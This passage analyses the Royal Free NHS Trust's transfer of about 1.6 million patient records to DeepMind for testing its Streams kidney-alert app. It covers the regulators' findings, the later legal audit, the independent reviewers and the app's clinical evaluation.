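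For a similar reason, the app's later benefits did not change the answer. Clinicians began to use Streams in early 2017, but the trust had needed a legal basis when it sent the records in late 2015. The app's benefits in 2017 could not show what patients had agreed to more than a year earlier. Most of the 1.6 million people whose records were sent would never have an alert, so many would get no care from the app. In July 2017, when the ICO announced its decision, the National Data Guardian wrote in *Communication, expectations, innovation* that a "laudable aim" did not by itself make it lawful to share identifiable data without asking people first.

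### Safety testing

The trust's best reply was that hospitals have to test software with real data. Powis had told Caldicott in July 2016 that this was normal practice and a requirement of ISB0160, an NHS standard for managing clinical risk when hospitals introduce IT systems. The hospital had to complete the tests before it could authorise clinicians to use the system. Tests with invented patients may not show that the app mixes up two people with similar names or drops a result that arrives in an unusual format, and such errors in a live system could harm someone.

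Some doctors agreed with the trust. Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Access to U.K. Health Data Deemed `Inappropriate'* (2017) quotes Mark Wardle, a neurologist who had founded an electronic patient records company. He was surprised that Caldicott thought it might be inappropriate to test direct-care software with real patient information, and argued that such tests were necessary in the last stages of development.

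Caldicott wrote that she and her panel "entirely accept the importance of careful clinical safety testing", in a passage that Royal Free London quoted in its public response. But she argued that testing and care are separate purposes, so a hospital that needs to test with identifiable records must find a legal basis that covers testing. The National Data Guardian (2018) repeated this to the ICO when she disputed a later audit of Streams, and added that the number of people and the breadth of the records also raised a question of proportionality.

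The scale of the transfer weakens the trust's reply. DeepMind's Cían Hughes estimated that testers opened the real records of only 200 to 300 patients before launch. A live test does need a feed that covers any patient who arrives, and DeepMind may have wanted to check that its system could handle the full volume. But the trust never explained why thirteen days of testing required it to leave several years of records about 1.6 million people with the company from 2015 until the launch.

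Caldicott said that implied consent was the wrong basis for testing, but in these letters she did not say which basis would have been right. Section 251 support, the statutory permission to use confidential records without consent, was one possibility, but the trust had not applied for it. She acknowledged that hospitals needed more guidance and said the Department of Health was looking into it. More than two years later, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, she was still supporting work by the Health Research Authority to clarify the rules.

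The lack of guidance explains some of the trust's confusion, but the trust could have worked in a more cautious order. medConfidential recommended that developers build a prototype with synthetic data, test it with clinicians away from patient care, and move to real data in stages with the necessary approvals. It had no major concerns about DeepMind's projects with three other London trusts, so it objected to how this project had used data rather than to the company working in the NHS.

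### Reasonable expectations

Caldicott relied on patients' expectations because implied consent is supposed to be real consent. Taylor and Wilson, who both sat on her panel, give the example of a patient who accepts a referral to a specialist. The patient knows roughly what will happen, so accepting the referral also means agreeing, without saying so, to the GP sending the relevant notes. Taylor and Wilson distinguish this from presumed consent, where a hospital assumes that patients would have agreed if asked. The Royal Free's patients did not know about DeepMind, so nothing they did could count as agreement to the transfer.

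Taylor and Wilson also explain how the trust could have come to rely on implied consent in good faith. In her 2013 review, Caldicott said that staff could infer consent for direct care, partly because patients expected such sharing. Some institutions then assumed they had consent for any activity they described as direct care, and they began to describe more and more activities that way. Asking what patients would expect restores the condition that had made implied consent legitimate.

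The courts have also supported the test. In her 2018 letter, Caldicott cited *Campbell v MGN* (2004), a case about press coverage of a model's treatment for drug addiction. Lord Hope said that a court should put itself in the position of a reasonable person who needs the treatment. Caldicott preferred this to asking whether a clinician's conscience would be troubled, and summed up her approach as "no surprises" for patients.

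The test is objective and does not depend on a survey of what each patient thought, which leaves room for disagreement. David Myers, a kidney patient and a governor of the Royal Free, said in the trust's public response that he would expect a hospital to test any new service thoroughly. Many patients would probably agree, but they could expect this without expecting a Google company to hold the records of everyone the hospital had treated over several years.

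Some lawyers doubt that the test protects patients well enough. Mourby (2025), in *Private by default*, points out that it depends heavily on the facts of each case and on the judge's view of them. In 2015 the Court of Appeal decided that a group of patients had no reasonable expectation of privacy when the NHS passed their information to the Home Office, because they could have anticipated it. On that reasoning, a hospital could weaken its patients' rights by warning them that it might share their data. Mourby proposes that courts presume patients have a right to privacy whenever someone uses their identifiable data for anything other than their care. The Royal Free patients had received no warning, which made Caldicott's conclusion easier to reach.

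### The leak to Sky News

The public did not see the February letter for almost three months. On 27 February, a week after Caldicott sent it, the trust and DeepMind issued a press release about the benefits of Streams that, according to medConfidential, did not mention her opinion. The NDG's office had received a request for the correspondence in December 2016 but withheld the letters while the ICO investigated. It added them to the National Data Guardian's *Request for information about Royal Free's work with DeepMind* only in August 2017.

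Sky News obtained the February letter and reported it on 15 May 2017. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) reports that the NDG's office confirmed the letter was genuine. The trust said it took the NDG's conclusions seriously but defended its testing as a "safety-first approach". DeepMind's clinical lead, Dominic King, told Sky News that the company "could have done better" at informing the public, according to Quartz's *A leaked letter is battering DeepMind's arguments*. Neither organisation accepted that the transfer had been unlawful.

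Both stressed that Caldicott's criticism applied only to the testing period, which was over, and the trust added that she had raised no issue with how Streams now worked. This was accurate. Her argument depended on the app not being in use, so it did not settle whether implied consent could cover everyone's records after the launch. medConfidential replied that its complaint had always concerned patients who had never had a blood test at the hospital or would never return to it. It believed that DeepMind was still receiving their data under the new contract and that Caldicott's reasoning applied there too, although she had not said so.

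The National Data Guardian's opinion did not bind the trust, and only the courts could rule on the common-law duty of confidence. The ICO still had to decide whether the trust had broken data protection law, and on 16 May it said its investigation was nearly finished.

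## 2017: The Information Commissioner's ruling

On 3 July 2017 Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, told the Royal Free by letter that it had not fully complied with the Data Protection Act 1998 when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. Her office, the ICO, had begun its investigation in May 2016, soon after the New Scientist article. With the letter it published an undertaking, a list of commitments it had asked the trust to sign. *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024) at one point misdates the letter to July 2016, but the ICO (2023) confirmed the 2017 date when someone asked for a copy.

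Denham ruled only on the period when the trust and DeepMind were testing Streams, before clinicians began to rely on it in February 2017. That period began on 18 November 2015, according to Inside Privacy, a blog run by the law firm Covington. She concluded that DeepMind had received the records for clinical safety testing, as part of the app's development. The rest of her reasoning depended on this finding, because a controller could justify the amount of data it used only by its purpose for using them.

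### The four breaches

Principle One required the trust to process data fairly and lawfully, and Denham found that it had done neither. On lawfulness, she agreed with Caldicott that testing was not direct care, so the trust could not rely on implied consent. According to Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* (2017), she wrote that the trust had no "valid basis for satisfying the common law duty of confidence" and had therefore breached that duty. Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that later acted for the patients in court, adds in *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) that the trust had not met the Act's conditions for using health data.

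The ICO could consider the duty of confidence only because Principle One required processing to be lawful in general. It had no separate power to enforce the duty, and its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) described common-law matters as outside the ICO's remit.

On fairness, Denham found that the trust had not adequately told patients what it was doing. She wrote that the processing "significantly differs from what data subjects might reasonably have expected" when they came to the hospital. She gave the example of a patient in the emergency department, who would not expect a third party to have access to their records in order to test a new mobile app.

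Under Principle Three, on data minimisation, Denham found that the trust had not shown that providing 1.6 million partial records for the tests was necessary or proportionate. Mishcon de Reya called this finding interesting because the Act did not explain how to judge whether data was excessive. A controller might hold too much information about each person or information about too many people, and Denham objected to the number of people.

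The Commissioner based her finding under Principle Six, which covered patients' rights, on the same lack of information, because patients who did not know about the tests could not object to them. Inside Privacy connects this to section 10 of the Act, which let people demand that a controller stop processing that caused them substantial damage or distress. Her point is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Schedule 1 of the Act, which confined Principle Six to requests and objections that people had made. The finding therefore added little to the one on fairness.

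Denham criticised the September 2015 agreement under Principle Seven, which covered security and contracts with processors. In a passage that Mishcon de Reya quotes, she faulted it for not restricting DeepMind to the "minimal possible data" and a limited set of purposes. She was also concerned that the trust had not completed a privacy impact assessment before the project began. She did not find that anyone had stolen or leaked the records, and DeepMind stressed that the ICO had raised no issue about their security.

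### The undertaking

The trust agreed to do four things, which the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists:

1. establish a proper legal basis under the Act for the DeepMind project and for any future trials
2. set out how it would comply with its duty of confidence in any future trial that used personal data
3. complete a privacy impact assessment, including specific steps to be open with patients
4. commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the Commissioner, who could publish them

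The ICO did not ban hospitals from testing software with real records, but it also did not tell the trust which legal basis to use for testing. Hogan Lovells' *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR's Lens*, a law firm's analysis from August 2017, points out that Denham's letter left this question to the impact assessment. The Act did not mention testing, and Caldicott had not answered the question either, so the trust had to find its own answer.

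The undertaking also left the records with DeepMind. In October 2016 the National Data Guardian had planned to suggest that the trust consider retrieving them, because nobody was using the app. By July 2017 clinicians at the hospital relied on Streams, and the ICO allowed them to keep using it while the trust made the changes. Taking the records back would have disrupted care by then, though not during the tests. But the trust kept the benefit of a transfer that the ICO had found unlawful, and some readers of Digital Health complained about this in the comments under its report.

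The trust accepted the findings and signed the undertaking. In its statement, the Royal Free assured patients that it had never used their information "for anything other than delivering patient care or ensuring their safety". The phrase "ensuring their safety" made the claim defensible, since the trust regarded the tests as a safety measure. But patients could not have learned from the statement that the ICO had rejected direct care as a justification for the tests.

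### Why the trust alone was in breach

Only a data controller had to comply with the eight principles, and Denham decided that DeepMind was not one. *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, quotes her description of the relationship as "one of a data controller to a data processor". In her view, the trust had kept its responsibilities as controller throughout the investigation. Because the principles did not apply to DeepMind, every finding was against the trust.

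This conclusion is in some tension with her finding under Principle Seven. A processor acts only on a controller's instructions, but she had found that the contract did too little to restrict DeepMind to the minimum data and to limited purposes. Caldicott's panel had thought that parts of the contract resembled an agreement between two controllers.

The two findings are compatible if the legal role depends on what a company does rather than on what its contract allows. According to DeepMind's evidence, it used the records only for Streams. However, Powles and Hodson had asked who made the important decisions, such as how many records to send and how many years they should cover. Denham's conclusion that the trust was in charge did not make public how the two organisations had reached them. Hogan Lovells noted that some commentators thought DeepMind was really a controller once the app was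 in live use, though probably not during the tests.

### Why there was no fine

The ICO's announcement gave no reason for not imposing a fine, and lawyers disagreed about whether it should have.

Mishcon de Reya expected a fine close to the £500,000 maximum because the breaches were serious and involved a large volume of sensitive data. *Royal Free and the Road to Hell* (2017), a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law, considered whether the ICO had imposed no fine because fining a hospital only moves money from one public body to another. It rejected this explanation because the ICO had often fined local councils, including Gloucester City Council, which was struggling to pay £100,000. A commenter on Digital Health's report recalled that the ICO had heavily fined another trust after old hard drives that a contractor was supposed to destroy turned up on eBay.

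A&O Shearman gave the best legal explanation, finding it hard to see how the breach could have met the Act's test of likely substantial damage or distress. In the eBay case, strangers could have bought patients' records, so the risk of harm was obvious. DeepMind kept the Royal Free's records in a locked data centre, and there was no evidence that they had leaked. Many patients may have been unhappy to learn that Google had their records, but the ICO would have had to show that substantial distress was likely.

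The ICO had some evidence for the Act's other condition, a deliberate breach or an ignored risk, because the trust signed the contract before it started its impact assessment. The decision not to fine was still defensible under the law of the time, though that law was badly suited to cases where a hospital kept data safe but should not have shared them. Penalties have since become much larger.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruling on Royal Free Hospital*, Nils Hoppe, a professor of ethics and law at Hannover, thought that asking for an undertaking instead of imposing a fine fit the ICO's "constructive and thoughtful" approach to the case. But an undertaking is not a statutory power, so if the trust had broken its promises, the ICO would have had to start again with a formal order.

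### How much data the tests needed

The trust and Denham disagreed about data minimisation partly because the trust judged the transfer of records by what Streams would need in daily clinical use, while Denham judged it by what the tests needed.

The High Court judgment, relying on Hughes's evidence, describes three phases of tests:

1. DeepMind tested the app's functions on its own, with automatically generated records of thousands of fictitious patients.
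2. DeepMind and the trust's biochemistry and IT staff connected the app to a live feed of made-up records, and checked that it raised alerts when it should.
3. Clinicians at the Royal Free tested it with real patients. They identified AKI in their usual way and compared their conclusions with those of the unreleased app.

Only the third phase used real records. It ran in several periods between December 2015 and December 2016, and the first three made up the thirteen days that Powis had reported to Caldicott. According to Hughes, clinicians tested the app only on patients the kidney team was treating at the time, and he estimated there were 200 to 300 of them.

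If that estimate is right, the proportion of patients whose records anyone opened was tiny:

1,600,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 5,300

1,600,000 ÷ 200 = 8,000

The testers therefore opened the record of one patient in every 5,300 to 8,000. Google and DeepMind argued that the ICO had misunderstood the tests when it wrote that they involved 1.6 million people. Timothy Pitt-Payne, the barrister for the patients' representative, replied that Denham had investigated before reaching her conclusion and that the court did not have the full details of that investigation. On appeal, the companies' barrister, Antony White, said that Denham's letter used general terms and that nothing contradicted Hughes's statement. Sharp and colleagues did not decide the point, because it did not affect whether the claim could go ahead.

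The two figures do not really conflict, since they count different things. Hughes accepted that all the transferred records were in Streams during the third phase. He said clinicians opened only 200 to 300 of them, and he called this the only processing of identifiable patient data during the tests. The Act defined processing much more broadly, to include obtaining, recording and holding data. DeepMind's software had also converted all the records into a format the app could display. So DeepMind processed about 1.6 million people's data in the legal sense, even if nobody looked at most of the records.

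The High Court discussed a similar question in the law on misuse of private information, which requires some positive act of use. It noted that storing information, or intentionally obtaining it, can be a misuse. On storage, it cited *Amann v Switzerland* (2000), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a prosecutor had interfered with a man's private life by creating and storing a card about him. An intrusion can occur even if nobody opens the record, though whether anyone does affects how serious it is.

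Google's lower figure also makes the problem of minimisation worse. If the tests needed the records of 300 people at most, it is hard to see why DeepMind had to hold those of 1.6 million while they took place. The other dimensions of the dataset raise the same question:

| | What the algorithm or the tests used | What DeepMind held |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 to 300, by Hughes's estimate | About 1.6 million |
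| History | One year | Up to four years (the agreement allowed five) |
| Information | Creatinine results and dates for the alert, and some history to check the display | Blood results, radiology reports, coded diagnoses and procedures |
| Place | Alerts for in-patients and emergency patients at the Royal Free Hospital | Records from three hospitals, and blood tests ordered by GPs |

The Royal Free had clinical reasons for some of these differences. It explained in its July 2016 letter that the app needed outpatient and GP blood tests to calculate a patient's baseline, even though it raised alerts only for people in the hospital.

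The letter's clinical reason for a longer history was that past illness affects how a doctor treats AKI. Older tests might show kidney stones, for example, or high potassium, which can disturb the heart. With only the year of results that the algorithm needed, the app could have calculated the alert correctly but left out information important for treatment.

Streams could have held one year of creatinine results for each patient and obtained the rest when it raised an alert, much as Powles and Hodson proposed. But the trust maintained that the app needed its own full store of data.

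The trust's clinical reason does not apply to the tests. In the third phase, clinicians diagnosed AKI in their usual way, from the hospital's own systems, so a gap in the app's data could not have caused a missed diagnosis. The testers needed some history for the patients involved, because they were checking that the app showed the same details as the hospital's records. They could have loaded the records of the kidney team's current patients at the start of each test and added new patients as they arrived. If DeepMind wanted to see how the app performed with a whole hospital's data, it could have generated more fictitious patients.

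The ICO moved closer to the trust's view in July 2019, when it reported that the trust had shown that "the processing of large volumes of data was required" during clinical testing to keep patients safe. It did not say how large the volumes had to be or why the tests needed them, and it did not withdraw its 2017 finding. The update is evidence that the trust had an arguable case for using more than a few hundred records, but it does not resolve Denham's objection to the use of 1.6 million.

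### Whether the tests refined the app

The trust's accounts of the tests are not entirely consistent. In July 2016 it told Caldicott that the tests were refining the app, but in December Powis (2016) denied that the trust had used patient data for development. Hughes went further in his evidence for the 2023 court hearing, saying that the clinical tests were not meant to refine the design or functionality, because DeepMind had already done that with synthetic data.

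The earlier letter deserves some weight because the trust wrote it during the tests, before Caldicott had told it that developing technology was not direct care. DeepMind also helped to write the letter, so the wording was not simply a hospital's misunderstanding of the software. But the trust also said in the letter that it did not use the historical data in the app for "any app improvement, machine learning or algorithm development purposes".

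Hughes's evidence suggests how both accounts could be partly true. He explained that on-site work had revealed problems with how the app handled the hospital's data. DeepMind then created synthetic cases that reproduced these problems, used them to fix the app and repeated all three phases of testing. On this account, developers did not work on real records, but they changed the app because of what they learned at the hospital, which most people would call refining it. Denham's description of safety testing as part of development fits this better than either the trust's first account or Google's later one.

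### Was DeepMind a red herring?

A&O Shearman argued that DeepMind's involvement was "in many ways, a red herring". If the trust had built and tested Streams itself, it would still have needed to tell patients, testing would have fallen outside direct care, and the trust would have lacked an obvious legal basis for using records without consent. The firm also objected to the term "data sharing", which usually means that two organisations each use the data for their own purposes, whereas DeepMind had processed it for the hospital.

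Hogan Lovells also pointed out that, under data protection law, a controller does not need a separate legal basis to pass data to a processor. Hospitals routinely use outside companies to store their records, and they could hardly function if each supplier needed fresh permission from every patient.

The argument is largely right about Principle One but weaker on the rest of the ruling. The criticism of the contract under Principle Seven arose only because the trust had brought in another organisation. Caldicott's panel also found that the published agreement did not cover the GP blood results that the trust had passed on. If the trust had tested the app on its own computers, the records would have stayed with an organisation that already held them lawfully for patients' care.

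Patients' expectations were central to Denham's reasoning, and DeepMind's identity also affected those expectations. Her example was a third party with access to a patient's record. A patient might expect the hospital's IT staff to test a new system but still be surprised to learn that a Google company held a copy of their medical history.

A&O Shearman was confident that DeepMind had not received the records for its own purposes. There is no evidence that DeepMind used them for anything except Streams, but Sharp and colleagues noted that the contract allowed the companies to do more, including developing capabilities that would improve their commercial prospects. A hospital testing its own software would not have had to rely on a company choosing not to use such a right.

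### The four lessons

On the day of the ruling, Denham published an ICO blog post for other hospitals, *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*. She wrote that hospitals do not have to choose between privacy and innovation, and that the trust could have avoided the failings and still done the same work. She acknowledged that Streams seemed to have produced good results, and that some people might think these justified a loss of privacy.

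Her next lesson was to carry out the privacy impact assessment during planning. The Royal Free had done one, but only after DeepMind had the data. By then the trust had decided how many records to send and on what terms, so the assessment could not influence the choices that caused most of the problems.

She also warned that a hospital should not process huge datasets just because cloud technology makes it possible, particularly in a trial. She wrote that the ICO had not "been persuaded that it was necessary and proportionate" to disclose 1.6 million records to test the app. On this approach, the hospital has to justify the amount of data, without its critics having to prove that less would have been enough.

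The last lesson was to know the law and follow it. She wrote that a hospital would not ignore health service legislation, and that it should treat data protection law the same way and get expert advice early. This was fair criticism of a trust that had not approached the ICO before the transfer. However, expert advice in 2015 might not have produced a clear answer, as both regulators were still saying that the rules on testing needed clarification.

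### DeepMind's admission

DeepMind responded the same day. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) said that the findings were about the Royal Free but that DeepMind also had to reflect on its own actions. In its hurry to make a difference, they wrote, the company had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data, as well as people's fears about a large technology company working in health. They said they had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and not as something that should also be accountable to patients and the public, and added, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

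They admitted that the 2015 agreement should have been much more detailed about the project and the rules for handling patient information. They also admitted that DeepMind had been wrong not to publicise the work when it began and had not done enough to involve patients. They said the company now published its NHS contracts, had a strategy for consulting patients, and had held its first large public event in September 2016.

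DeepMind's tone had changed considerably. Less than two months earlier, its health team had sent the journal a long complaint about Powles and Hodson's paper. Now DeepMind accepted much of two of the paper's main criticisms, that the original contract was too vague and that nobody had told the public.

The apology was still limited. Suleyman and King did not say that DeepMind should have held fewer records, or that it had broken any law. They reported that the ICO was not satisfied that the tests had a legal basis, without saying whether they agreed, and they emphasised that DeepMind had been only a processor. They also wrote that the company had appointed its independent reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". It had announced them about nine weeks before the New Scientist article.

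## 2016 to 2023: New contract, audit and closure

On 10 November 2016, before either regulator had reached a conclusion, the trust and DeepMind ended the original agreement, which the trust had made with Google UK Limited, and signed two new contracts as part of a five-year partnership. A services agreement described what DeepMind would supply, and an information processing agreement governed how it handled the records. The trust told Caldicott that the new terms brought "more clarity and precision" and that DeepMind would act as its data processor (Royal Free London, 2016). DeepMind published both contracts on its website with few redactions, whereas the public had learned of the original agreement through a freedom of information request.

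In its press release for the deal, *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership*, Royal Free London promised to redirect more than half a million hours of staff time a year to patient care, which it compared to having over 150 more nurses.

The contracts tightened the rules but covered a wider product, since Streams became a general viewer for patient records as well as an alert app. They also left in place the January 2016 memorandum of understanding, which included ideas for predicting deaths and managing beds.

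The trust reduced the amount of patient history in Streams in two steps. In 2016 and 2017 it had DeepMind delete everything from before about November 2014. In November 2019, according to the High Court, it ordered a second large deletion, which left only data from 1 January 2018 onwards, less than two years of history compared with up to four at the start. The deletions did less to reduce the number of people whose records were in the app, which had been Denham's main objection. In October 2017, after the first deletion, an ICO official still referred to more than a million records in the app.

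Few DeepMind staff looked at patient records. Hughes recalled that clinicians reported faults less than once a month on average. To fix a fault, an authorised employee might have to open a record, for example to remove a blood test filed under the wrong patient. Before each update, an employee also compared the old and new versions of the app using the records of about 10 to 15 patients.

### The independent reviewers

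Julian Huppert, a former MP, chaired the panel of nine unpaid reviewers that DeepMind had announced with Streams. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's *Annual Report* (2017) describes their terms. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to spend on any experts they chose. They signed no secrecy agreement, could speak to the press, and had only to publish a report each year.

For their first report, in July 2017, the reviewers commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. He concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and found no evidence that it had breached confidence or its contracts with the trust. The reviewers therefore treated any legal problem with the tests as a matter for the Royal Free and declined to comment further. They had no authority to review the trust, so they did not examine how the two organisations came to send 1.6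 million people's records, which was what most critics wanted to know. medConfidential complained that the report "answers none of the obvious questions".

The panel did more on matters within DeepMind's control. It hired a security company, First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks testing the app, the servers and the data centre. The testers found eleven weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium.

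The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's second report, its *Annual Report* (2018), addressed the company's future. The reviewers had seen no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, but DeepMind had not settled how its health work would make money. They wanted it to avoid locking hospitals into its systems. They also asked what would stop Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, from overriding DeepMind's promises, or a new chief executive from dropping them. They advised entrenching the separation from Alphabet so that the promises would last.

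DeepMind promised on its website that data "will never be connected to Google accounts or services". The reviewers asked the company to explain what this meant, because its breast-screening research was going to use Google's cloud.

The panel's independence was also becoming less secure. The reviewers thought unpaid work was unsustainable and proposed that each be paid £6,157 a year. Under the new arrangements, they would give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI, the post Suleyman held, would have the final say on new members. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" and said they made the company better.

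### The Linklaters audit

The undertaking of July 2017 required the trust to commission an audit. The trust chose the law firm Linklaters, which reported in May 2018. Linklaters' *Digital health and medical confidentiality* (2018) summarises the audit as finding that the trust's use of Streams was lawful, though some things could be better. Royal Free London added that the auditors had found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams and under the trust's direction, and had found nothing that cast doubt on its security.

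King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, listed three recommendations that affected DeepMind:

- The contract should require DeepMind to tell the trust if it thought the trust's instructions broke data protection law.
- DeepMind should keep checking the activity of staff who had remote access to the systems.
- The trust should end the 2016 memorandum of understanding.

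DeepMind accepted the first and third recommendations and said the memorandum was no longer relevant to its work. The first recommendation was sensible, but it would have changed little in 2015, because DeepMind believed the transfer was lawful.

Computer Weekly quotes the auditors' conclusion that using confidential information for testing was lawful, "provided that it is genuinely necessary for that purpose". They also concluded that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, although Denham had found the opposite a year earlier. The necessity condition seriously weakened their defence of the tests, because Denham had also found that the trust had not shown why the tests needed 1.6 million people's records.

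The auditors gave two main reasons. The first was that testing was a form of care, because its sole purpose was "eventually using Streams to provide care to those patients". The trust had already made this argument, which was weak because most of those patients would never have an alert. The second reason was new and concerned how to decide whether anyone had breached confidence.

### Conscience or expectations

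On 9 August 2018 Denham wrote to Caldicott to ask for her opinion of the audit, acknowledging that Caldicott's view of confidentiality "might be quite different" from the auditors' (ICO, 2018). Caldicott replied on 21 August that she fundamentally disagreed with the auditors (National Data Guardian, 2018).

The auditors argued that a hospital breaches confidence only if the disclosure would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. They relied largely on *Source Informatics* (2000), a Court of Appeal case about a company that wanted to buy information from pharmacists about what doctors prescribed, with the patients' names removed. The court decided that providing this information would not trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience, because the patients' privacy was not at risk.

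Caldicott had two objections to this use of the case. It concerned anonymised information, while the Royal Free had sent records that identified people. The court had also decided it before the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force. The Act allowed people to rely on their right to a private life in British courts. Caldicott cited *A v B plc* (2002), in which Lord Woolf called confidence cases from before the Act "largely of historic interest only".

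She supported her own test, the patient's reasonable expectations, with *Campbell v MGN*, as before, and with guidance from the NHS and the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors. She also cited *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Supreme Court case about what doctors must tell patients before treatment, as evidence that medicine was moving away from paternalism.

The auditors also thought that a breach of confidence required some detriment to the patient, but Caldicott replied that interfering with a person's reasonable expectation of privacy was enough. The cases she cited included *Source Informatics* itself.

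The choice of test probably decides the Royal Free case. A reasonable kidney specialist might have no qualms about sending records to a secure server to test an app that could save lives, but a reasonable patient who had come in for an X-ray two years earlier would be surprised to learn that a Google company held the result. The conscience test has some advantages. The duty of confidence has long been concerned with whether the recipient of the information acted fairly, and a clinician can apply the test before deciding. But it leaves the judgement to the profession that wants to use the data. Caldicott also had the better legal argument, since a pharmacist could have a clear conscience in *Source Informatics* because nobody could identify the patients.

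When patients later sued Google and DeepMind, the judges also considered reasonable expectations, although the claim was for misuse of private information rather than breach of confidence.

### Implied consent in live use

Caldicott's objection to the tests did not settle whether implied consent covered everyone's records in live use. Victoria Cetinkaya, a policy officer at the ICO, discussed this problem in emails with Simon Gray, the director of Caldicott's office (Gray and Cetinkaya, 2017). She asked about the panel's own description of implied consent, which referred to decisions about "an individual's health and care". Most people whose records were in Streams would have no such decision made because of the app, since only patients who came back to the hospital and had a blood test could benefit. She wondered whether this made implied consent a problem for the million-plus records.

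Ten days later Gray noted that his office had given her "informal guidance" by telephone and would provide formal guidance if she needed it. The emails do not record what the guidance was, so they leave the most important question about the app's daily use unanswered.

Caldicott came closer to an answer in a letter of August 2018, when she wrote that questions of proportionality remained for both "the testing and operation" of a system that held so much data and would help relatively few people. She compared the system to risk stratification for case finding, in which software searches a local population's records for people at high risk so that their doctors can offer them care. In July 2016 Powis had told her that Streams was different from such searches.

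In February 2019 Cetinkaya followed up on this comparison. Emails released with Gray's and Cetinkaya's include a reply from Jenny Westaway of Caldicott's office. She wrote that organisations running these searches work under section 251 support, and that the NHS number is the only identifier in the data. She also expected them to assess whether the search was necessary and proportionate, and whether they could leave out people with a minimal chance of being selected.

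If the same standards had applied to Streams, the Royal Free would have needed to consider excluding most of the people whose records it sent. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a population search produces a list of people to contact, whereas Streams responded to blood tests, and the hospital could not know in advance which patients would have one.

The ICO closed the case in July 2019. It reported that the trust had done everything the undertaking required, including a data protection impact assessment under the new 2018 law and better privacy information for patients. It had "no further outstanding concerns" about how the trust was then using the data. It also rejected the auditors' conscience test as inconsistent with "current accepted thinking".

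The trust had passed the audit, but both the ICO and the NDG had rejected one of the audit's main legal arguments. Caldicott published the correspondence that August and called the case "a cautionary tale". She and the ICO were still promising hospitals clearer guidance.

### The clinical evaluation

UCL researchers led an evaluation comparing the Royal Free Hospital with Barnet and published it in July 2019. They also compared the months before the launch (May 2016 to January 2017) with those after it (May to September 2017). The team that received the alerts also followed a set treatment protocol, so the study covered a whole care pathway. At the Royal Free, 47 doctors and nurses shared six iPhones. Two doctors checked all the alerts from both hospitals, and the researchers counted only confirmed cases of AKI.

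Connell and colleagues reported on patients who arrived in the emergency department with AKI. A companion paper, *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019), covered patients whose alerts came later in their stay. The main measure in both papers was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 120% of its baseline by the time they left hospital. The results below are odds ratios, meaning the odds of an outcome after the launch divided by the odds before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

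| | Emergency patients | Patients already in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney recovery, odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.03 (0.56 to 1.87) | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.71) |
| Death within 30 days, odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.44 (0.19 to 1.01) | 1.18 (0.55 to 2.52) |
| Median time from alert to specialist review | 11.5 minutes | 14 minutes |

Recovery among patients already in hospital showed no immediate change either. The confidence intervals are wide, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Emergency department staff missed fewer cases and dealt faster with drugs that were harming the kidneys, after a median of 145 minutes instead of 207.5. Changes in the time to treat sepsis and blockages were small enough to be due to chance. Cardiac arrests fell sharply at the Royal Free but also fell at Barnet, which was running its own improvement programmes.

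Royal Free London announced that the app had cut detection "from hours to minutes". The researchers had no comparable figure from before the launch, because specialists had not previously reviewed alerts in this way. The times in the table show that the team responded quickly, but not how much time the app saved. Clinicians told the researchers that the app saved them a couple of hours a day, but neither of the two papers on clinical results tested the promise of half a million hours a year.

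The best-known result was a saving of about £2,000 per patient. For patients already in hospital, the researchers compared the average cost of an admission in the same months of 2016 and 2017:

Royal Free: £12,177 − £9,853 ≈ £2,323

Barnet: £7,508 − £7,307 ≈ £201

The difference between the two falls gave the published saving of £2,123 per admission (95% confidence interval £222 to £4,024). Using a longer period before the launch, the researchers found a saving of £1,631. Neither figure included the cost of the technology, so the study did not show whether Streams saved the NHS money overall. The researchers estimated that it would if it cost less than about £1,600 per admission.

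The researchers could not explain the saving. They named shorter hospital stays as one of the main contributors, but another of their analyses found that patients stayed longer at both hospitals after the launch.

The trust announced in a press release that costs had fallen from £11,772 to £9,761. Those were the Royal Free's figures for the longer period, not adjusted for Barnet. The adjusted saving for that period was lower, at £1,631. Digital Health's headline, *DeepMind's Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds* (2019), credited the whole saving to the app, and a reader objected that the study had not evaluated the app alone.

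The evaluation also used patient records without patients' consent. UCL's research office classed it as service evaluation, which does not need consent, and the trust pseudonymised the data before sending it to the university. The hospital could therefore study its own results with far less identifiable information than it had given DeepMind to run the app.

### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, five months after the reviewers had advised DeepMind to strengthen its separation from Alphabet. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) wrote in *Scaling Streams with Google* that they wanted the app to become "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere", and that patient data would remain under the hospitals' strict control.

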